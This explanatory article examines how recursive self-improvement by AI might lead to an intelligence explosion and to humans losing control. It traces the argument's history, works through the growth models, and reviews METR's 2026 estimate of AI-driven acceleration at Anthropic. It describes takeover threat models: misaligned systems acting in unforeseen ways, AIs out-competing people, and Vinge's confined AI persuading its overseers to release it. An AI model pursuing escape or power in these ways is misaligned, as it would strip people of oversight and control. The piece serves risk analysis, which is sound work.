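# Unforeseen actions and out-competition by rapidly self-improving AI: how humans might lose control of their future

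## What is being claimed, and where did the argument come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought. Some of the people who build and study AI think humans could lose control of their future to it. In one scenario, AI systems come to do most of the work of developing better AI. Each generation could then help build a more capable successor, and systems far more capable than any person might exist within a short time. Humans might then no longer decide what happens to them, either because these systems act in ways nobody anticipated or because they out-compete people for resources, work and influence.

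The argument has six premises, of which the third and fourth are alternatives:

1. AI systems can speed up AI research, including the research that produces their own successors.
2. The gain can compound quickly, so that years of progress take months.
3. The resulting systems act in harmful ways that people cannot foresee, or
4. they out-compete people, with or without any attack.
5. Their lead in capability becomes power over the world.
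6. People do not correct course in time.

In *recursive self-improvement*, the process behind the first two premises, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. The term covers a company whose AI systems design and test its next model, as well as a program that rewrites its own code. An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which this loop makes AI progress much faster than before. It might end in *superintelligence*, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every kind of intellectual work.

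Unforeseen actions and out-competition are separate ways humans might lose control of their future, so an objection to one may not apply to the other. Unforeseen actions are dangerous mainly when the system is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Its actions may then serve an end that people would have rejected had they seen it coming. Surprise alone does little harm. When a chess program finds a winning move its programmers never considered, they are pleased because they wanted it to win.

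Out-competition could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A firm that handed its decisions to AI might outsell a firm that waited for human managers, and a government might hand over its own decisions for fear of a rival that already had. People could lose control of their future through a long series of choices that each seemed sensible to whoever made them. If engineers learned to give AI systems exactly the intended goals, they would remove the danger of unforeseen actions but leave this one largely unchanged.

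Speed also affects unforeseen action and out-competition differently. Fast progress makes unforeseen action more dangerous because developers have little time to study one system before the next arrives. Out-competition could happen over decades, although a faster pace would leave people less time to retrain, vote or legislate. Someone who doubts the second premise therefore has good reason to worry less about the argument as a whole, but little reason to dismiss the fourth.

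The last two premises have to hold on either route, and neither follows from the others. A system can be brilliant and still lack money, machinery or people willing to act on its plans. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the general point that evidence for one step of such a pathway does not automatically support the rest. For instance, a strong result on a reasoning test is evidence about the early premises, but not about whether institutions would respond.

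### Models, rewards, agents and benchmarks

Most of the systems in the current debate are built around a large language model, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers first train the model on text. The model predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and a training program compares the prediction with the real text and shifts the values slightly to make the correct one more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can write, translate and program. Developers do not write these skills into the model line by line, and nobody can tell what it will do in a new situation simply by reading the values.

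A further stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, usually follows. The model attempts a task, and a person, a program or another model gives the attempt a score, called the *reward*. In a programming task, the reward might be one point if the code passes a set of tests and zero if it fails. The training program then changes the model's numerical values to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward is a number that the training program uses, and the model need not enjoy or want it. Reinforcement learning matters to the argument because it strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, which may differ from the behaviour the developers had in mind when they chose how to score the task.

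An *AI agent* is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line, that works through a task in repeated steps. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. If a website is slow, a chatbot can suggest causes, but an agent can search the server's records, edit the code and test the repair, perhaps without a person approving each step. Agents are central to the argument because a system that only answers questions depends on somebody else to act.

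Researchers compare AI systems using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A programming benchmark might contain several hundred real software faults and score a system by the share it repairs. The score gives some evidence of how well the system repairs faults of that kind, but it does not establish whether the system could do a programmer's job, which involves vague requests and changing priorities.

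### What humans would lose

*Disempowerment* is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future. Extinction is the extreme case, but people could also survive, even comfortably, without any say in what happens next. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it. By this definition, a country that lets AI systems run its power grid is not permanently disempowered as long as it can still replace those systems with human engineers.

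They treat extinction as a separate endpoint because it requires more explanation. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, and some could probably adapt to a disaster that destroyed most institutions. To argue that humans would go extinct, one has to explain why intervention and adaptation would fail and why nobody would survive. An argument for disempowerment doesn't need that step, but it does need to explain why the loss would be permanent.

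### From Butler to Bostrom

The idea of out-competition is much older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. Butler applied Darwin's theory of evolution, published four years earlier, to clocks and steam engines. He suggested that usefulness to humans shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals, and so "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected people to end up like horses and dogs, kept and on the whole treated kindly. He proposed destroying every machine, and said that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

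The letter is at least half a joke, but it describes humans losing power without being attacked or going extinct. Butler thought the machines would look after people because they needed people to repair them and to make new ones. He noted that machinery already helped to make machinery, but he thought its independence lay in the remote future. If recursive self-improvement extended from software to factories, machines would no longer need people for repairs and manufacturing, and people would lose that safeguard.

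Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, added that machines would overtake humans quickly. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) predicted that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He reasoned that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, in the way described in *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler had reworked his letter. Turing did not explain how machines would take control.

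The mechanism came from Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. The mathematician John von Neumann had come close in 1949, when he observed that machines above a critical level of complexity could build machines more capable than themselves (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early texts on the subject by lukeprog, 2012). In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) applied the idea to intelligence. He wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

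Six years later, Good (1965) published the version that nearly every subsequent writer quotes. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people ever had to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

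The argument is neat, but it is easy to read too much into it. The definition describes a machine that is better than people at designing machines. It does not specify how much better each successor would be or how long each would take to build, and the growth equations meant to fill this gap came later. Good was also not simply a pessimist, since his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design later machines, and asked who he was to guess what principles they would use. By 1970, in a passage that lukeprog reproduces, he was explaining that an off switch might not be enough because the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots.

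Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought Good had described the runaway but had not pursued its worst consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He used the word "singularity" for the point at which existing models of the future stop working. He thought even the researchers who set it off might not expect it, because they would believe they were only adjusting a few settings. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

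Vinge also gave reasons why people would fail to prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first. He thought confinement would fail too, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that got the masters to open the door. The thought experiment is persuasive that such a prisoner could escape, but it assumes the prisoner wants to, which is the misalignment premise again. Vinge allowed that the whole thing might never happen, for example if the brain does far more computing than most estimates suggest and hardware progress levels off first.

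Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, approached the subject through competition between humans and machines. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he pictured a "postbiological world" of self-improving machines and argued that machines would have enormous advantages over people even if they were only as clever. In a later book, *Robot*, he compared humans to the South American marsupials that lost out to mammals from the north. Robot industries competing among themselves for matter, energy and space would drive prices beyond what people could pay, even if no robot wished anyone harm. Moravec thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output and using the revenue to support people.

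Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these ideas to a much wider public in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for the magazine *Wired*. He quoted Moravec's prediction alongside a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the murderer known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski wrote that if machines made all their own decisions, it would be "impossible to guess" how they might behave. He thought people would let machines decide more and more because the machines decided better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". He doubted that people would hand over power on purpose or that machines would seize it. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning.

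Both unforeseen action and out-competition are therefore in the essay, and people sometimes cite it for the whole argument. But Joy stressed the danger of self-replication, in engineered organisms and microscopic machines as much as in robots, because a robot that copies itself can become many, while a bomb explodes only once. This mechanism differs from Good's, since a copy need not be any cleverer than the original. Joy also recorded a calmer view from the computer designer Danny Hillis, who told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis may have been right about the pace, but the slide into dependence that Kaczynski described is also gradual, and it happens through people getting used to the changes.

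Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argued in his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* that people judge artificial minds by their experience of human ones. As a result, he argued, they misjudge what an AI might do and underestimate how powerful it could become. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, restates Good's loop more plainly, saying that machines that had made themselves smarter would spot further opportunities for improvement.

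The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014). He compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on themselves, although no human set out to rule them. He gave the fifth premise much more attention than most earlier writers had, arguing that the first superintelligence might get far enough ahead to achieve almost anything it valued and to defeat attempts to stop it. It might harm people because they were in the way of an unrelated goal, without hating them. Much of this depends on how fast the system improves, because one that makes a decade's worth of progress in a month may leave every rival behind, while one that needs ten years will probably have competitors throughout.

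## How could AI research done by AI turn into runaway progress?

The improvements in Good's loop might come faster each time, or more slowly until they stop. Better AI systems supply more research labour, which speeds progress up, but each improvement also tends to take more labour to find than the last, which slows progress down. Most recent work on the intelligence explosion adapts a model of these two effects that economists had developed from studying research by humans.

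### One trip round the loop

Researchers at an AI company propose changes to how a model learns, write the code and decide which results to believe. The loop begins if an AI system takes over part of this work, because the company can then try more changes in the same time. It still has to test them, usually by training one small model with the change and another without it and comparing the two. These experiments use computing power, or *compute*, and reasoning alone can't fully replace them.

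Changes that pass the tests improve the software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses "software" to mean the data, algorithms, code and processes that go into AI research, which is almost everything except the machines. Some improvements raise efficiency, so a system does the same work with less compute, while others raise capability, so it can do work that earlier systems could not. The feedback loop is complete when the company uses the new system for research. Greater efficiency lets the company run more copies on the same computers, and greater capability lets it hand over more of the tasks.

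The supply of AI labour could be very large from the start, because training a model takes far more compute than running it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) estimates that a company could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies on the compute it used for training, rising to many millions within a few years. Eth and Davidson caution that the first systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of processing to do what an expert does in one second of thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

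In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes trying a small version of the loop. He asked a commercial AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch and then improve it, and the system did both without further help. The new model was far weaker than the one that built it, which is unsurprising given how little compute an ordinary user gets. AI systems can therefore carry out many of the steps, but the loop becomes self-reinforcing only if the successor is better at research than its maker. Conitzer thinks it is unclear how much we can learn from such demonstrations about whether that will happen.

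Most of the models below assume fixed hardware, so they test whether software improvements alone could keep the loop accelerating. Economists call such acceleration a *software intelligence explosion*. New chip factories take years to build, while a cycle of software improvement could plausibly take months. Hardware would probably grow too, which would make progress faster than these models imply.

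### The growth equation

A toy model in Forethought's report shows the two effects. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months for it, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing.

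Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. Two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, the following doubling takes a little over a month, and the total time never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the doublings speed up only if each one takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

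The general version is a single equation:

dA/dt = k · A^p

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, k is a constant, and p measures how strongly progress feeds back on itself. If p = 1, A grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same time. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

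Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how p follows from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work when people work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to make discoveries twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) reflects how ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.7 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls by about 38% every time A doubles.

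In Jones's model the researchers are people, and their number does not depend directly on A. Once AI systems do the research, it does. With a fixed stock of compute C, the labour supply is C · A, since doubling efficiency doubles the number of copies that the computers can run. Replacing L with C · A gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and so p = 1 + λ − β. The extra labour adds λ to the exponent and the growing difficulty of research takes away β. Progress speeds up by itself if λ is larger than β.

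Many authors report a different number, the *returns to research*, r = λ/β, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the same equation, if research effort grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Both r and p are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Researchers like r because they can estimate it from the period when people did all the research, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

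The two numbers are not interchangeable, though. With λ = 1 and β = 0.7, p is 1.3 and r is about 1.4, but with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.2, p is still 1.3 and r is 2.5. Confusingly, Ord uses the letter r for the exponent called p here.

The table shows what the equation implies if the first doubling takes 12 months. The values of p are examples, not estimates.

| p | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time until the model diverges |
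|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.81 | 56 months | about 64 months |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 90 months | about 179 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 120 months | never |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 167 months | never |

A difference of 0.2 in p moves the date of divergence by more than nine years. The starting speed matters just as much. If the first doubling took one month instead of twelve, every time in the table would be a twelfth as long, and a thousandfold gain would take only 14 months even in the slowest row. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation of AI research might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from around six months to one or two.

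Software can therefore improve quickly even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case with r = 0.7, no duplication and a first doubling that takes one month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. They roughly compare this with the recent yearly improvement of leading systems from software, hardware and spending combined. The thirtyfold improvement would happen when AI systems could already do all of AI research.

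### What happens when progress comes in rounds

The equation assumes that every tiny gain takes effect immediately. In practice, a company has to finish designing, training and testing a system before the system can help with the next one. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, shows that this delay changes the result substantially.

If p = 2, a very strong feedback, and units are chosen so that A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, the continuous equation diverges after exactly 12 months. If the same rule instead works in yearly rounds, with A rising by A² at the end of each year, A has only doubled after 12 months. It then goes to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million at the end of the fifth year. This growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but A remains finite at every date because there have been only finitely many rounds, each adding a finite amount.

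Ord proves that growth in rounds diverges in finite time only if it meets two conditions. The gains must add up without limit, and the *generation time* (how long one round takes) must shrink towards zero fast enough for all the rounds to fit into a finite period. If the rounds shorten that quickly, adding the same small amount each time would be enough.

Ord's illustration comes from a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years. Solomonoff imagined that AI systems took over the research behind this trend, so that each doubling of computing speed also doubled the speed of the researchers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years, and by then the model has gone through infinitely many doublings.

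The model diverges only if the rounds shrink fast enough for their total length to stay finite. Suppose the rounds took two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on, each lasting two years divided by its round number. They would become arbitrarily short, but their total length would grow without limit, so the model would never diverge. If the rounds in Solomonoff's example stopped shrinking at six months, computing speed would quadruple every year from then on, which is rapid but ordinary exponential growth.

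Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades, and improving the main training stage of a language model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but the gains probably run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. He expects growth to speed up as machines replace people, then become a fast exponential as generations reach their minimum length, and finally plateau.

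Training time is the most obvious minimum today on how long each round of improvement takes. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could shorten training as software improves. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could cut each run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful system. They conclude that retraining would probably delay a software explosion without preventing it. That may be right about rapid progress, but it is less convincing about divergence, which would require training times to keep shrinking forever.

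However, the argument that humans could lose control requires only that years of progress happen in months, not that growth becomes infinite. Even if rounds of improvement could never take less than a month, a year of month-long rounds that each doubled efficiency would raise it about 4,000-fold. Ord makes a similar point about a constant tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into every year without changing the shape of the curve. His theorem is a good reason to distrust forecasts of infinite growth, but it gives little reason to expect a manageable pace.

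### Are the returns high enough?

The most widely used estimates of r come from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI. The paper compares improvements in several kinds of software with the growth in research effort, using the number of researchers in each field as a stand-in for effort. Forethought reports the paper's central estimate for image recognition as 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The other central estimates were 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle, 1.1 for a common method of mathematical optimisation and 0.8 for computer chess.

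Four of the five figures are above 1, but the range for image recognition includes values above and below 1. The measure of effort is crude, because counting researchers ignores changes in how good they are. The image recognition figure also measures the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to operate one. Improvements in the two often go together, but nobody has shown that they always do.

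Eth and Davidson adjust these numbers upwards. They argue that techniques applied after the main training stage multiply the gains, perhaps by as much as two, and that new capabilities might double the figure again. Based on these multipliers, which are judgements, their best guess is that r is currently between 1 and 4, before accounting for fixed hardware. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, models the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software, but it draws heavily on the same Epoch estimates, so it isn't independent evidence that the returns are high.

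*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) is the most thorough attack on these growth assumptions. The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the hypothesis that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He regards this as an extraordinary claim and thinks its defenders should provide correspondingly strong evidence.

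One of Thorstad's main reasons for doubting runaway progress is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept chips improving only by spending vastly more on research. Thorstad sees no reason why AIs doing research would escape this, because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, whoever works on them.

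He is right about the difficulty, but the growth equation already includes it as β. Runaway progress depends on whether the extra labour outweighs it, and the chip industry is a surprisingly good example of high returns. To offset an 18-fold fall in productivity, research effort had to rise about 18-fold, or slightly more than four doublings. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times over the same period, which gives an r of around 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates for hardware, between 5 and 7, but warn that these may be somewhat too high. Chip progress did not run away, because people rather than faster chips did the research, and their numbers grew much more slowly.

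Thorstad's point about duration is harder to answer. Even if r is above 1 now, it has to stay there while AI systems improve by many orders of magnitude. He cites a well-known 1960 model that fitted the accelerating growth of world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. He makes the same objection to the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that more intelligent designers produce proportionately better designs. Chalmers's example, the gap between Turing and an average person, is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

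Ord, who takes the possibility of an explosion more seriously than Thorstad does, agrees that past returns can't settle whether one will happen, because whether growth diverges depends on the whole future curve, and a stretch of slow growth can be followed by faster growth. He still counts returns above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as limited evidence against it.

Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero, since there is presumably a best possible program for any given computer. They doubt that this limit lies just above human level, because being the first species clever enough to do science doesn't make humans the cleverest possible. They also expect the first AI systems that can fully automate AI research to use far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests room for improvement. But they cite a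 study of algorithms in general in which almost half of the types examined had barely become more efficient on large problems over several decades, so some parts of AI software may already be close to their limits.

So Thorstad has a strong case against confidence in the hypothesis as he defines it, but a weaker one against a shorter burst of growth. Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times more efficient, and r would only have to stay reasonably high for that long.

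Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. For example, exponential growth in compute has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction. But this conclusion depends on the scale. Ord points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, which determines the odds of winning. A program that gains the same number of rating points every year therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Neither scale measures how much better a system has become at AI research, which is what matters for the loop. Thorstad is right to ask for a clearer measure of intelligence, but his own argument needs one too.

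### Tasks that AI cannot do

Thorstad's remaining worry is bottlenecks. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process enormously and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. The growth equation leaves this out because it assumes that enough copies of an AI system can do any amount of research.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects that that assumption implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead models research as many different tasks, only some of which AI systems can do. In this model, people do the rest, and slow progress on any task holds back the research as a whole.

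In this model, software progress accelerates only if two kinds of returns are both above 1. Efficiency returns measure how many times the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns measure how quickly AI takes over the tasks that still need people, which raises the limit human labour sets on progress. If only efficiency improves, huge numbers of AI researchers eventually end up waiting for a few people, while capability gains alone spread the same compute more thinly over a growing list of tasks.

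In the model, progress can explode even though AI never fully automates research. The arithmetic of Thorstad's example helps to explain why. If the share of the work that only people can do shrinks from a tenth to a hundredth, the maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Progress can therefore keep accelerating if that share keeps shrinking quickly enough.

Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). He ran the model many times with inputs drawn from their ranges of uncertainty. An explosion occurred in 49% of the runs, and efficiency returns were the weaker of the two in 80% of them. The speed of efficiency progress accounted for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined, and published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten.

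Under the model, recent trends are compatible with either outcome, even before accounting for any shortage of compute for training or experiments. The 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, partly because the model leaves out those shortages. The capability estimate also depends on how fast AI systems have progressed to longer software and research tasks, and on an assumption about how task lengths are distributed.

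### Could a shortage of compute stop the loop?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of compute that could each become scarce: compute for running AI researchers, for training new models and for experiments. The third is the most debated. As software improves, a company can run more AI researchers on the same hardware, but it still has the same number of chips for testing their ideas. If every good idea needs a large test, a million researchers may achieve little more than a thousand.

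Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, more labour can make up for a lack of compute, for instance by choosing experiments carefully. If it is below 1, progress requires both inputs, and extra researchers without more compute eventually add almost nothing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for the loop. When σ is above 1, their condition for an explosion is still that λ must be larger than β. When σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and growth can explode only if β is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves. In that case, even a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so they think the possibility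 of an explosion depends almost entirely on σ.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily compute can substitute for researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, which suggests that the two inputs are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 2.58, well within the range that allows an explosion.

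They then changed one assumption, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. Leading models had grown enormously, so a test that was informative for a small model might reveal little about a large one. Measured this way, an experiment had become more expensive relative to researchers' pay, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

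Neither number deserves much confidence. The sample has just 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that this especially weakens the second estimate, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The second version still has one advantage. Taking the size of leading models into account changed the estimate greatly, but it should have made no difference if raw compute were the right input.

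Eth and Davidson answer the compute objection in several ways. Better software lets each experiment use less compute, so a company can run more of them on the same chips. AI researchers could also catch errors before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on methods that need little compute. Researchers can also predict the results of large experiments from small ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

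The reply about cheaper experiments works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. Whitfill and Wu note that better software makes experiments and full training runs cheaper in the same proportion. If companies use the savings to build more powerful models, and useful experiments have to grow with those models, the number of useful experiments doesn't increase. Prediction from small experiments is more promising, but a fixed advantage in prediction doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion either. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at prediction, so that they could learn about ever larger models from the same limited supply of experiments. That seems possible, but there is no direct evidence for it yet.

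Past returns may also overstate what software research can achieve on its own, for a related reason. Researchers made their discoveries while compute was growing quickly, and each increase in scale may have brought new easy improvements. Eth and Davidson accept that these would run out if hardware were fixed, and they lower their best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between roughly 0.5 and 2. The new range is also a judgement, and the outcomes within it differ greatly. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and researchers don't duplicate each other's work. If r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so software becomes about eight times more efficient in the first seven months and doubles again by month 15. If r = 2, efficiency becomes infinite in the continuous model before the end of the fourth month.

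## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Most estimates of the returns to research come from a period when people did all the research. AI systems now do part of the work at the companies that build them, so researchers can look for a speed-up directly. The most detailed attempt is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

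### What METR found at Anthropic

The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined staff surveys, records of training compute and headcount, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the team did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on scores that Anthropic supplied.

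The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the true uncertainty is wider. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies across benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

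Adding models from other developers to the analysis lowered the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models look worse than they are.

It is also hard to tell a lasting change of pace from a single leap. During this period, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models than its earlier Opus line. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and no other change, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Three recent unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed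 up its own development*. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and found that it also fits quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, which would still be a substantial acceleration.

Something other than AI could have caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, it subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding on training compute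 only partly addresses this explanation, because a company can also spend more on researchers, experiments and data.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the study, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the missing parts include METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

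METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. There is some reason to trust that judgement, because METR took no fee and thought beforehand that a marked acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the importance of compute. Even so, the estimate of 1.9 deserves more weight than the 80%, because outsiders can at least redraw the chart behind the 1.9.

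### Why Anthropic's own figures were lower

In April 2026, Anthropic described the effect of AI as "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress (Kwa, 2026). In an August report on its models' risks, it said that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled its speed. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one indicator in that version.

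METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

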